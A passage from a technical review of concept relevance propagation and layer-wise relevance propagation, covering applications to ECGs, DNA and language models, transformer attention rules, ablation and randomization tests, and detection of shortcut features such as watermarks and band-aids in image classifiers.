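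The most useful result came from a single error, in which the detector labelled a roof window as a white car. PCX flagged the prediction as unusual because a channel for the side windows of white vehicles had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype. The user could therefore see both that something had gone wrong and what it was. However, the paper does not report how often PCX flags wrong detections, or how often it flags correct ones.

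### Heartbeats

A conditional map is useful only if people can read the input. In the 2022 paper, Achtibat and colleagues tried CRP on electrocardiograms, which doctors read as curves. They trained a small convolutional network to sort heartbeats from 47 people into five types. Each input is a curve of 150 measurements covering 1.2 seconds. The filters slide along the curve, and a conditional map colours the parts where a channel mattered. The reference examples are short pieces of other curves, cropped to the channel's receptive field as for photographs.

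One example is the end of a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a steep fall in the signal and a slight rebound after it. CRP linked these parts of the curve to separate channels and traced those channels to simpler ones in the first layer, where one channel responded to high values and another to low values.

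In a higher layer, channel 41 had the most relevance for this type of beat on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had learned the beat's distinctive shape, a high peak followed by a valley. But the channel accounted for only 4.4 percent of the absolute relevance, against an average of 1.6 percent across the 64 channels. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same channel as detecting a "low, rising signal", so the short pieces of curve could be interpreted in more than one way. The network classified 89 percent of the beats correctly, compared with 93.4 percent for a deeper one.

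### DNA

DNA is harder to read, because a coloured string of letters means little even to a biologist until somebody matches it to a known pattern. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, from October 2026, therefore added further steps to CRP. Its statistical test had reduced the 352 units of the zebrafish network to 112 whose relevance carried information about differences between cell types. To find out what each of these units detects, the researchers

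1. took the 1,500 stretches of DNA most specific to a cell type and kept the 500 in which the unit had the most relevance for that type;
2. computed a conditional map for each stretch, from the output for that cell type through the unit to the DNA letters;
3. used software to find short patterns that recur in the highlighted parts;
4. looked for the closest match among 1,019 known motifs, the patterns to which the proteins that regulate genes bind.

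Several units in the first layer matched motifs of proteins with known roles in the corresponding cell types, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut. Motifs of the SOX family were common among units for neural cells. The network was trained without information about motifs, so these matches are better evidence than names people make up after looking at examples. But a database of 1,019 motifs offers many chances for a partial match. The study's error control also covers only the choice of units, not their maps or motifs.

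CRP's main contribution was to show which cell types the network used each unit for, which activation cannot show. However, relevance alone did not identify the useful units. In the study's simulation, half of the units that the network used detected patterns with no effect on the true values. In one run, five of these were among the eight units with the highest relevance, while the test picked exactly the eight useful units. The maps of the five were as clean as those of the useful units, so a clear conditional map is no evidence that a network has learned something true about its subject.

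### Why transformers break the basic rule

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In an attention layer, every token collects information from others. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares queries with keys to get scores, and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

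$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query.

Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. We assume its relevance is also 5.

The basic rule fails at the product $AV$ because it assumes that one factor is a fixed weight, whereas the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$ both depend on the input. Suppose the output has a relevance of 5. Holding $A$ fixed assigns 3 and 2 to the values, and holding $V$ fixed assigns 3 and 2 to the attention weights, so doing both doubles the total relevance to 10.

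Passing relevance back unchanged, as is done for ReLU, causes a different failure with softmax. Softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight, so the score of 0 receives relevance, and the next step toward the input has to divide by 0. If the 0 is the sum of contributions of 2 and −2, adding an epsilon of one millionth to the denominator turns a relevance of 1 into about 2 million and −2 million. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports relevances of up to $10^{15}$ in the language model LLaMa 2 with this rule, compared with at most 4 under the paper's own rule.

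Layer normalization divides each token's numbers by a measure of their overall size. As with CLIP's similarity scores, doubling all the inputs hardly changes the output, so the gradient-based contributions add up to almost zero. LRP then assigns more than 99 percent of the relevance to a constant term and doesn't propagate that share any further.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads (copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel) and layer normalization as the main reasons for unreliable explanations. It treated the attention weights and the divisor as constants. In the example, the values get 3 and 2, and the total stays at 5. But no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the method can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the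 early implementations also left out the MLP blocks. These are the fully connected layers between attention layers, and they contain the neurons that most later studies examine.

### The AttnLRP rules

AttnLRP keeps the epsilon rule for linear layers and passes relevance unchanged through simple activation functions. It adds three rules for the remaining steps.

The first rule is for the product of attention weights and values. It divides the relevance of each output among the terms of the sum and then splits each term equally between its two factors. Summing over all the outputs that use a weight gives

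$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon} \, R(O_{jp}).$$

The rule for $V_{ip}$ is the same with a sum over $j$. In the example, the terms receive 3 and 2, so the attention weights get 1.5 and 1, and so do the values. An equal split is fair in the sense that setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. Heydari and colleagues instead gave all the relevance to one factor in their gates, so the scores for such products depend partly on convention.

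For softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the actual scores $x_i$, where $s_i$ are the resulting weights and $R_i$ their relevance:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big).$$

The score of 1.1 gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or −0.41. The negative sign is right because attending to this token pulled the output towards 4, below the average of 5. The score of 0 gets 0, so the relevance doesn't explode in the next step. Each query and key then gets half of the relevance of the terms it contributed to, by the same rule as for $A$ and $V$.

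In layer normalization, relevance passes through the division unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant. The usual linear rules cover the other parts, such as subtracting the mean. *XAI for Transformers* uses the same rule for the division, but Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues show that it also follows from Deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point of zero.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. In the example, the attention weights had a relevance of 2.5 and passed on −0.41, so 2.91 of the original 5 went to a constant term. The researchers defend this by arguing that softmax gives positive weights even when all the scores are zero, much as a bias would. But the loss can be systematic. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the formula gives its scores almost no relevance, and about half of the relevance that entered the head is lost. Relevance on the skip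 connection around the head is conserved. Comparing neurons in different layers could therefore understate the relevance of those that act through attention.

Transformers get each token's position from a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 paper, points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding. Omitting it also violates conservation and loses any relevance that belongs to a token's position instead of its content.

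To test AttnLRP, the researchers removed parts of the input from the most relevant to the least, and then in the opposite order. The first three columns of the table give the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. The last two columns give how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer to a question about a text. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

| Method | Vision transformer | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, next word | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
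| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The new softmax and product rules made a clear difference for LLaMa 2 and a very large one for Mixtral, which contains additional gates and softmax steps. For the vision transformer, nearly all of the gain came from using the gamma rule in the linear layers to reduce noise. The researchers suggest skipping softmax in such models if speed matters. AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass, whereas methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for each token, so a long text can require thousands.

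These tests score input tokens. They are only indirect evidence that the relevance of a hidden neuron is right.

### Single neurons in language models

AttnLRP computes a relevance for every neuron in one backward pass, so a user can then rank them all. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues did this for Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant. To interpret it, they collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most and used AttnLRP to find the words responsible for the activation, which were about cold temperatures.

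A second way of interpreting neurons used no examples. An active neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the token's representation, and comparing this vector with the vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. For neuron 3948, these included "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

The researchers then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron for dryness changed the answer to "desert". These experiments are better evidence for the labels of the amplified neurons than for the relevance ranking, because strongly amplifying a neuron for sweets might make the model write about sweets after almost any prompt.

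The study chose its sentences by activation maximization rather than relevance maximization, and it started its maps from the neuron's activation. The maps therefore show what activates the neuron in general, not which words of the prompt acted through it to produce "Arctic". A user could also compute a conditional map that shows those words. The documentation of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, recommends the same combination of activation maximization and relevance for labelling neurons and sparse autoencoder latents.

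Other work on language models uses relevance only to rank parts of the network and produces no conditional maps. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at the attention heads because it needed only a score for each head. It found that a few specialized heads contributed most to the model's output and that the rest could be removed. RelP, cited in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), uses relevance to find circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task.

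### Neurons for particular languages

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons that LLaMa 2 needs for one language but not for others. They computed the relevance of every MLP neuron for many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, then selected the neurons whose relevance had high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the other two.

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution:

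$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. This is a questionable way to find neurons that a language needs. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on half of the Vietnamese texts and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. One with a relevance of 10 on a single text in a hundred has a kurtosis of 98. The method would prefer the neuron that matters for one text in a hundred.

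Le and Li use kurtosis only to pick candidates, which they then test by setting the neurons to zero. If $\Delta$ is the loss of accuracy in the target language, $\Delta'$ the largest loss in another language and $S$ the original accuracy in the target language, they compute

$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta'}, \qquad Q = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}.$$

A high score requires a large loss in the target language and small losses elsewhere. The table shows percent accuracy on four-option multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give 25%. The last column is the score for masking the same number of random neurons.

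| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – | – |
| English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Masking the Vietnamese neurons reduced Vietnamese scores to the level of guessing, but it also lowered English scores by more than 10 points. Masking the Chinese neurons was less effective than masking random ones, although the paper states that CRANE beat random masking in every setting. It also lowered Vietnamese scores more than Chinese scores. On open-ended questions, which GPT-4o graded, CRANE beat random masking for all three languages.

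LAPE, an earlier method that selects neurons by activation, had almost no effect, with scores of at most 0.03 on the multiple-choice tests. This suggests that relevance finds neurons that matter more to the model. But LAPE also uses a different statistic, which may account for part of the difference. Applying the kurtosis step to activations would have shown how much came from relevance.

Le and Li also masked the same neurons in the chat version of the model. Masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 40.7 to 28.7 percent and the English score only from 47.2 to 44.3, which looks much more selective. But masking the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 7 points and the English score by 3, and masking the Chinese neurons also lowered the Vietnamese score most. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that CRANE finds generally important neurons and the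 model's Vietnamese is easily disrupted.

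## Testing whether the scores reflect what the model uses

A channel can have a high relevance score without having much effect on the network's prediction. The most direct check is to switch the channel off and see whether the prediction changes, as Le and Li did with their language neurons. Researchers have also tested the LRP rules by changing the class or the network's weights and checking whether the explanation changes.

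### Switching off channels in order

Achtibat and colleagues ran a channel ablation test on VGG-16, using 250 random ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with a probability above 50 percent. For each photograph, they ranked the channels of one layer by relevance. They then set the channels to zero one by one, starting with the most relevant, until all were off, and recorded the output after each step. They repeated the test in reverse order.

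The last convolutional layer has 512 channels and gave these averages:

| Percentage | Channels that hold this share of the positive relevance | Channels removed to cut confidence by this much, most relevant first | The same, least relevant first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 58 | 14 | 508 |
| 90 | 74 | 16 | 509 |
| 95 | 100 | 20 | 510 |

About 300 channels played no part in an average prediction. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that a person can get a good overview of a prediction by looking at a small fraction of the channels.

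The ranking clearly contains information about what the network uses, but the small numbers in the third column are easy to misread. Suppose a class has a logit of 10 and the only other class with a non-negligible probability has a logit of 6, so that softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98. If removing some channels lowers the first logit to 4 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability drops to 0.12. Confidence falls by 88 percent, although the channels supplied only 60 percent of the logit. If the recorded confidence is a softmax probability, the 14 channels may hold much less than 85 percent of the evidence.

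The result in the last column is less impressive than it looks. The network kept some of its confidence until only a handful of channels were left, but this order first removes the channels that counted against the class, which usually raises the class's score. The few channels that remain are all strong evidence for the class.

In an early and a middle layer, removing the most relevant channels first generally lowered the model's confidence more slowly, and removing the least relevant first lowered it sooner. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that many classes share simple features, such as edges and colours, which can partly replace one another.

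### Limits of the ablation test

A ReLU channel is often zero in normal use, but probably no photograph sets the 14 most relevant channels to zero and leaves the other 498 unchanged. Some of the drop in confidence may occur because this state is so unusual. Replacing a channel's activations with its average, or with its activations for another image, is a gentler test and can give a different result. If a channel's activation is 6 and its average is 5, setting it to zero lowers it by 6, while setting it to the average lowers it by only 1.

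Relevance also uses zero as its baseline, which makes the test easier to pass. In the earlier worked example, $h_1$ had a relevance of 6, and setting it to zero lowers the output by exactly 6, from 3 to −3. VGG-16 has only fully connected layers above its last convolutional layer. Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule in those layers, so the scores for the last convolutional layer are close to gradient times activation. For this layer, the test mainly shows that a linear estimate of how removing a channel changes the output is good enough to rank channels.

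Scores can rank channels correctly and still have the wrong sizes. If removing three channels separately would lower the logit by 10, 5 and 1, then scores of 40, 3 and 2 give the right order but greatly exaggerate the first channel's share. A better test of size is to remove each channel separately and compare the effect with the channel's score.

The ablation test also does not check the conditional maps. A channel's score depends on the rules in the layers above it, but its map also depends on the rules in the layers below. If those lower rules were wrong, the ranking would not change and the test would still succeed. To check a map, a researcher could cover the pixels it highlights and see whether the channel's activation falls. Dreyer and colleagues came closest to this when they replaced the backgrounds behind detected objects and measured the change in each channel's relevance.

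Another weakness is that Achtibat and colleagues compared their ranking only with its own reverse, not with a random order or a ranking by activation or gradient. Their test therefore cannot show that relevance is better than a simpler score. In later tests by Dreyer and colleagues, relevance did better than activation, though sometimes only narrowly. In the flood study by Heydari and colleagues, it did not clearly outperform the gradient. The evidence that relevance ranks channels better than activation is therefore fairly good, but its advantage over gradients in convolutional networks is doubtful.

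Achtibat and colleagues also compared two layers of a ResNet-34, whose skip connections let information bypass most layers. One layer received about 52 percent of the relevance on average, and switching off its channels strongly affected confidence. The other received about 0.6 percent, and mean confidence was still over 80 percent after they had switched off all its channels. The comparison roughly tests the size of the scores and shows that a user can ignore some layers. But these two layers are extreme cases, and they don't establish that a layer with 6 percent matters twice as much as one with 3 percent, so the doubt that Xiong and colleagues raised about comparing layers remains.

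### How the z-plus rule loses information about the class

The most serious criticism of LRP is that some of its rules, those that drop negative contributions, can produce nearly the same heatmap whatever the later layers compute, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie*.

The argument starts by writing the z-plus shares of one layer as a matrix $Z$. Each column belongs to one upper neuron and lists the shares that its inputs receive, so no entry is negative and each column adds up to 1. To send relevance down through $n$ layers, LRP multiplies by one such matrix after another:

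$$\mathbf{r}_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, \mathbf{r}_n.$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix has the form $\mathbf{c}\boldsymbol{\gamma}^\top$, so multiplying it by any vector $\mathbf{r}_n$ gives

$$\mathbf{c}\,(\boldsymbol{\gamma}^\top \mathbf{r}_n).$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so the starting relevance can change the heatmap's brightness or reverse its sign, but the pattern is always $\mathbf{c}$.

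To see how quickly this can happen, suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B, which pass relevance down in the same shares at each layer. Under z-plus, A passes 0.7 of its relevance to A in the layer below and 0.3 to B, while B passes 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. For comparison, suppose the proportional rule gives shares of 2 and −1 for A, and −1 and 2 for B.

| Layers passed | Z-plus, starting from A | Z-plus, starting from B | Proportional, starting from A | Proportional, starting from B |
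| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 5, −4 | −4, 5 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.44 | 14, −13 | −13, 14 |

After three layers, the z-plus results are almost identical, though they started from different neurons. The proportional results are still easy to tell apart, but they have grown to many times the original relevance, an instability that makes heatmaps noisy.

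Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The score was close to 1 for z-plus and similar rules, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for methods without this problem. They also started the backward pass from two sets of random numbers and measured the cosine similarity of the results. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost all the modified rules, but the proportional rule and the related method DeepLIFT did not converge.

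Sixt and colleagues also tested a composite very close to the one that CRP normally uses. On VGG-16, its heatmaps changed when the network's later weights were changed. But areas of the image seemed only to get brighter or darker, without different details being picked out in them, because convergence started as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem even at the coarse scale. A composite can thus separate a dog from a cat on the other side of the picture, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues found, and still fail to show which details of the dog mattered to the prediction.

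How much this criticism affects CRP depends on the layer. It doesn't apply to channel scores in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, because the backward pass has not yet used z-plus when it reaches that layer. Scores in lower layers are more vulnerable, such as those in the bird classifier's concept atlas, which uses a ResNet-34 layer with 16 convolutional layers above it. Skip connections may slow the convergence, but the ResNet-50 result suggests that they do not prevent it.

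Conditional maps have the opposite pattern and are most exposed when the channel is in a late layer, because more z-plus layers lie between the channel and the pixels. Masking all but one channel resembles the test with random numbers, because both change the relevance that enters the layers below. If those layers have converged, two channels that are relevant at the same position will get nearly the same fine detail there. The maps would still show correctly where each channel was relevant, at the coarse resolution of its layer. But the fine detail would come from the image and the lower layers, and a user might mistake it for a description of the channel.

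Sixt and colleagues wrote before CRP existed, so they did not test conditional maps. A researcher could test them by choosing pairs of channels with relevance at the same position, propagating relevance back from that position alone, and measuring how similar the two maps in each pair are. If they were very similar, CRP's pixel-level resolution would add little to a coarse activation map. Until someone runs this test on the network in question, the fine detail in a map from a late layer deserves less trust than the channel's score.

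### Tests with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a related test in 2018 that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back toward the input. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so an explanation of its decisions should change. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) repeats the criticism that methods with modified backward rules often produce nearly the same picture after the weights are randomized.

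The main reply came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently.

Binder and colleagues first point out that two kinds of test give conflicting results. LRP does worse than gradient methods on tests that randomize the model's weights, but better on tests that cover parts of the image. For the second kind, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each picture with blurred copies and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Several versions of LRP found patches that mattered more to the prediction than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

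One reason for the conflict is that the randomization test rewards noise. The usual similarity measure contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is small and the method that produced them gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

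Another reason is that randomizing the upper layers does not change everything:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a lake or a lawn, no upper layer can use it, so a good explanation leaves it blank before and after.
- In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry most of the signal past a randomized layer. The class scores after randomizing one late layer were strongly correlated with the original ones, so the heatmap was right to stay almost the same.
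- Strongly active channels tend to have the largest influence even when the weights above them are random. For two equally large groups of activations, one at least $K$ times as strong as the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a neuron when the stronger one contributes positively is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arctan(K)/\pi$. For $K = 5$ this is about 6 percent.

These are good reasons not to rank explanation methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change somewhat, and recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check. They also concede that covering parts of an image creates unnatural pictures, and that the result depends on what the researcher covers those parts with.

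The reply is less convincing as a defence of conditional maps. Sixt and colleagues compared two classes without changing the trained network, so the point that some structure survives random weights does not apply to their comparison. Noise also cannot explain their theorem about non-negative matrices. The argument about skip connections fails for a channel inside a ResNet block, because CRP's mask removes the relevance that went around the block. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, only the part of the heatmap that passed through the randomized layers changed much, so a conditional map through those layers should change a lot too.

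The point about strong activations partly supports the critics. If strongly active regions dominate a heatmap regardless of the layers above them, a conditional map may mostly show where the lower layers are active. The map still helps locate the part of a reference example that a channel responded to, but it is weaker evidence about why the network chose a class.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* suggests a similar compromise, treating these heatmaps as showing the information a network used rather than as scores for the inputs. On that reading, a conditional map can show that a channel used the stripes on a bird's breast, but the sum of its pixels over the breast does not reliably measure that region's share of the prediction. Concept atlases and regional rankings would be affected most because they depend on such sums.

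### Dependence on the chosen rules

Even without convergence, changing the rules changes the scores, as in the first small network. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge "the pain of choosing the right attribution variant" and note that different architectures need their own rules. They add that other backward methods can replace LRP within CRP, which makes the method more flexible but gives users more ways to get a different answer.

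Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to choices that a paper leaves unstated, including modified backward rules, the baseline that stands for a missing feature, and the use of unrealistic inputs. The last two also affect ablation tests. Stating the composite, its parameters and the treatment of skip connections would at least let others repeat a CRP analysis.

Different rules do well on different tests, so one test does not settle which rules are best. Repeating the analysis with another rule or method to see which conclusions remain is safer, as Chormai and colleagues did with Shapley values.

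### Direct intervention in language models

The clearest recent evidence in favour of relevance comes from language models. Researchers often measure a component's effect in these models with activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, copy the component's activations from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so researchers look for estimates that need less compute.

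The usual estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a component's activations by the gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that it explained only 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects of connections between components, and typically overestimated them by a factor of about two. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

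$$\hat{c} = (\mathbf{n}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{n}_{\text{original}}) \cdot \boldsymbol{\rho}.$$

Here $\mathbf{n}$ contains the component's activations in each run, and each entry of $\boldsymbol{\rho}$ is a unit's relevance divided by its activation. Attribution patching uses the same formula with the gradient in place of $\boldsymbol{\rho}$.

The difference matters in transformers because layer normalization involves division. For example, the output $y = a / \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ is 0.8 when $a = 4$ and $b = 3$. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is only 0.072, because raising $a$ also raises the divisor. LRP treats the divisor of 5 as a constant, which gives a coefficient of $1/5 = 0.2$.

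| New value of $a$ | Actual change in $y$ | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.29 | −0.80 |
| −4 | −1.60 | −0.58 | −1.60 |

The gradient is better for the small change, but LRP is exactly right for the two large ones. Patching usually makes large changes.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". They used 100 pairs of prompts, in which the two people swap roles between the first prompt and the second. In eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, they compared the relevance and gradient estimates with the results of activation patching. Relevance matched those results more closely overall, especially for the MLP blocks and the residual stream, the running representation that each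 layer adds to. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.956 for relevance and 0.006 for the gradient.

This is much stronger evidence than the original ablation test, because it includes a rival method and compares the scores with the size of each effect. But a correlation would be the same if all the estimates were too large by the same factor, and a few components with very large effects can dominate it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also added up the scores of all the units in each component, so the figure of 0.956 is good evidence that relevance finds the right components, but not that it finds the right neurons inside them.

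A second experiment used smaller units, the latents of sparse autoencoders in the small model Pythia-70M. The researchers used relevance to find the latents responsible for making verbs agree with their subjects. The resulting circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as one found with integrated gradients, the best gradient method. Relevance was faster because integrated gradients, though more accurate than a single gradient, needs many more steps.

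These results don't apply directly to image classifiers. In a ReLU network without biases, the proportional rule already matches gradient times activation, so there is no such gap. The method also measures a change between two prompts, whereas CRP divides the output for a single input. For CRP on convolutional networks, the closest comparison is still the test in which Xiong and colleagues removed pairs of channels.

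### Networks with exact contributions

Another response to these doubts is to build networks whose internal contributions can be calculated without special propagation rules. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticize the assumption that each channel represents one concept, and argue that explanations added after training may not match what a network does. Their model uses the concepts to calculate its predictions.

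It uses B-cos layers, which have no biases. A unit in such a layer multiplies the usual weighted sum by a factor that depends on how well the input matches the weights:

$$y = (\hat{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \, |\cos(\hat{\mathbf{w}}, \mathbf{x})|^{B-1}.$$

The weight vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ has length 1, and $B$ controls how much the output shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions. Suppose $B$ is 2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. An input of (3, 4) points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is the weighted sum, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. An input of (5, 0) has the same length, but its weighted sum is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

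For any given input, the factor is a known number, so each layer acts as a matrix and the whole network as a product of matrices. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder also has no biases, between two layers. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so there is no reconstruction error left to explain. The logit is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the logit for "school bus".

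Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions measured concept importance better than existing approximate methods, and that the model remained competitive on ImageNet. The main advantage over CRP is that the user doesn't have to choose an epsilon or decide where to use z-plus, and no attribution is lost to biases. All classes also share the same concepts, so the user can see which concepts led to a mistake.

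Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than its contribution. In the example with inputs 3 and 4, the second input contributed 3.2 of the 5. Without it, the weighted sum is 1.8, but the cosine also falls to 0.6, so the output is only 1.08, a drop of 3.92. The contributions describe the matrices that the network applied to the original input, and changing the input changes those matrices. An ablation test is therefore still useful for such a model, as it is for CRP.

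FaCT's larger drawback is that a hospital or regulator cannot use it to examine an existing classifier. They would have to replace the classifier with a new model, which may have learned different concepts. CRP works on the existing network, but its scores are less certain.

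## Finding and correcting learned shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers also call it a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. A network that relies on a shortcut can score well on test images from the same source as the training data, because they contain the shortcut too, but fail on images from elsewhere.

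### A watermark on a safe

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to trace one shortcut through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. To find the channels responsible, they ranked the channels of one upper layer by their relevance inside that band. Channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 ranked highest.

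The images that activated these channels most strongly showed white strokes and did not suggest a watermark. The relevance-based examples showed lettering, as mentioned earlier for channel 361.

A search for other classes in which channel 361 was highly relevant then turned up "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Many photographs in these classes had similar watermarks. Conditional maps for channel 361, starting from the correct class of each photograph, marked the lettering. Some of the watermarks are so faint that a person checking the dataset could easily miss them.

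The researchers tested how much the watermark mattered by setting the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the network recognize the safe, but they were not decisive. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also works correctly on safes without a watermark, but one photograph is limited evidence for this. The test also removed everything else those channels detect, such as thin white lines on the safe itself. Editing the watermark out of many photographs would be a more direct test.

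Deleting channel 361 would be a poor remedy, because the search found that the network also used it legitimately, to recognize the whiskers of a puma and the threads of a spider web. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting only the classes in which the channel acts as a shortcut.

### Band-aids, bare skin and shirt collars

A shortcut in a medical classifier could do harm. Many of the photographs of skin lesions in the ISIC 2019 dataset show colourful band-aids. Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on this dataset to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles and other conditions. Using CRP, they found a channel for colourful band-aids in an upper layer (channel 248) and one for yellow in the first layer (channel 12). For a photograph with a band-aid, each was the most relevant channel in its layer.

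They then inserted the band-aid into other predictions without editing any pixels. They took the upper layer's activations for a photograph with a band-aid, $\mathbf{Z}_b$, and blended them into the activations $\mathbf{Z}$ for a photograph without one:

$$\mathbf{Z}(\alpha) = \mathbf{Z} + \alpha\,\mathbf{M} \circ (\mathbf{Z}_b - \mathbf{Z}).$$

The mask $\mathbf{M}$ is 1 where the band-aid was and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. If an activation under the mask is 2 in the original and 6 in the band-aid photograph, it becomes 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

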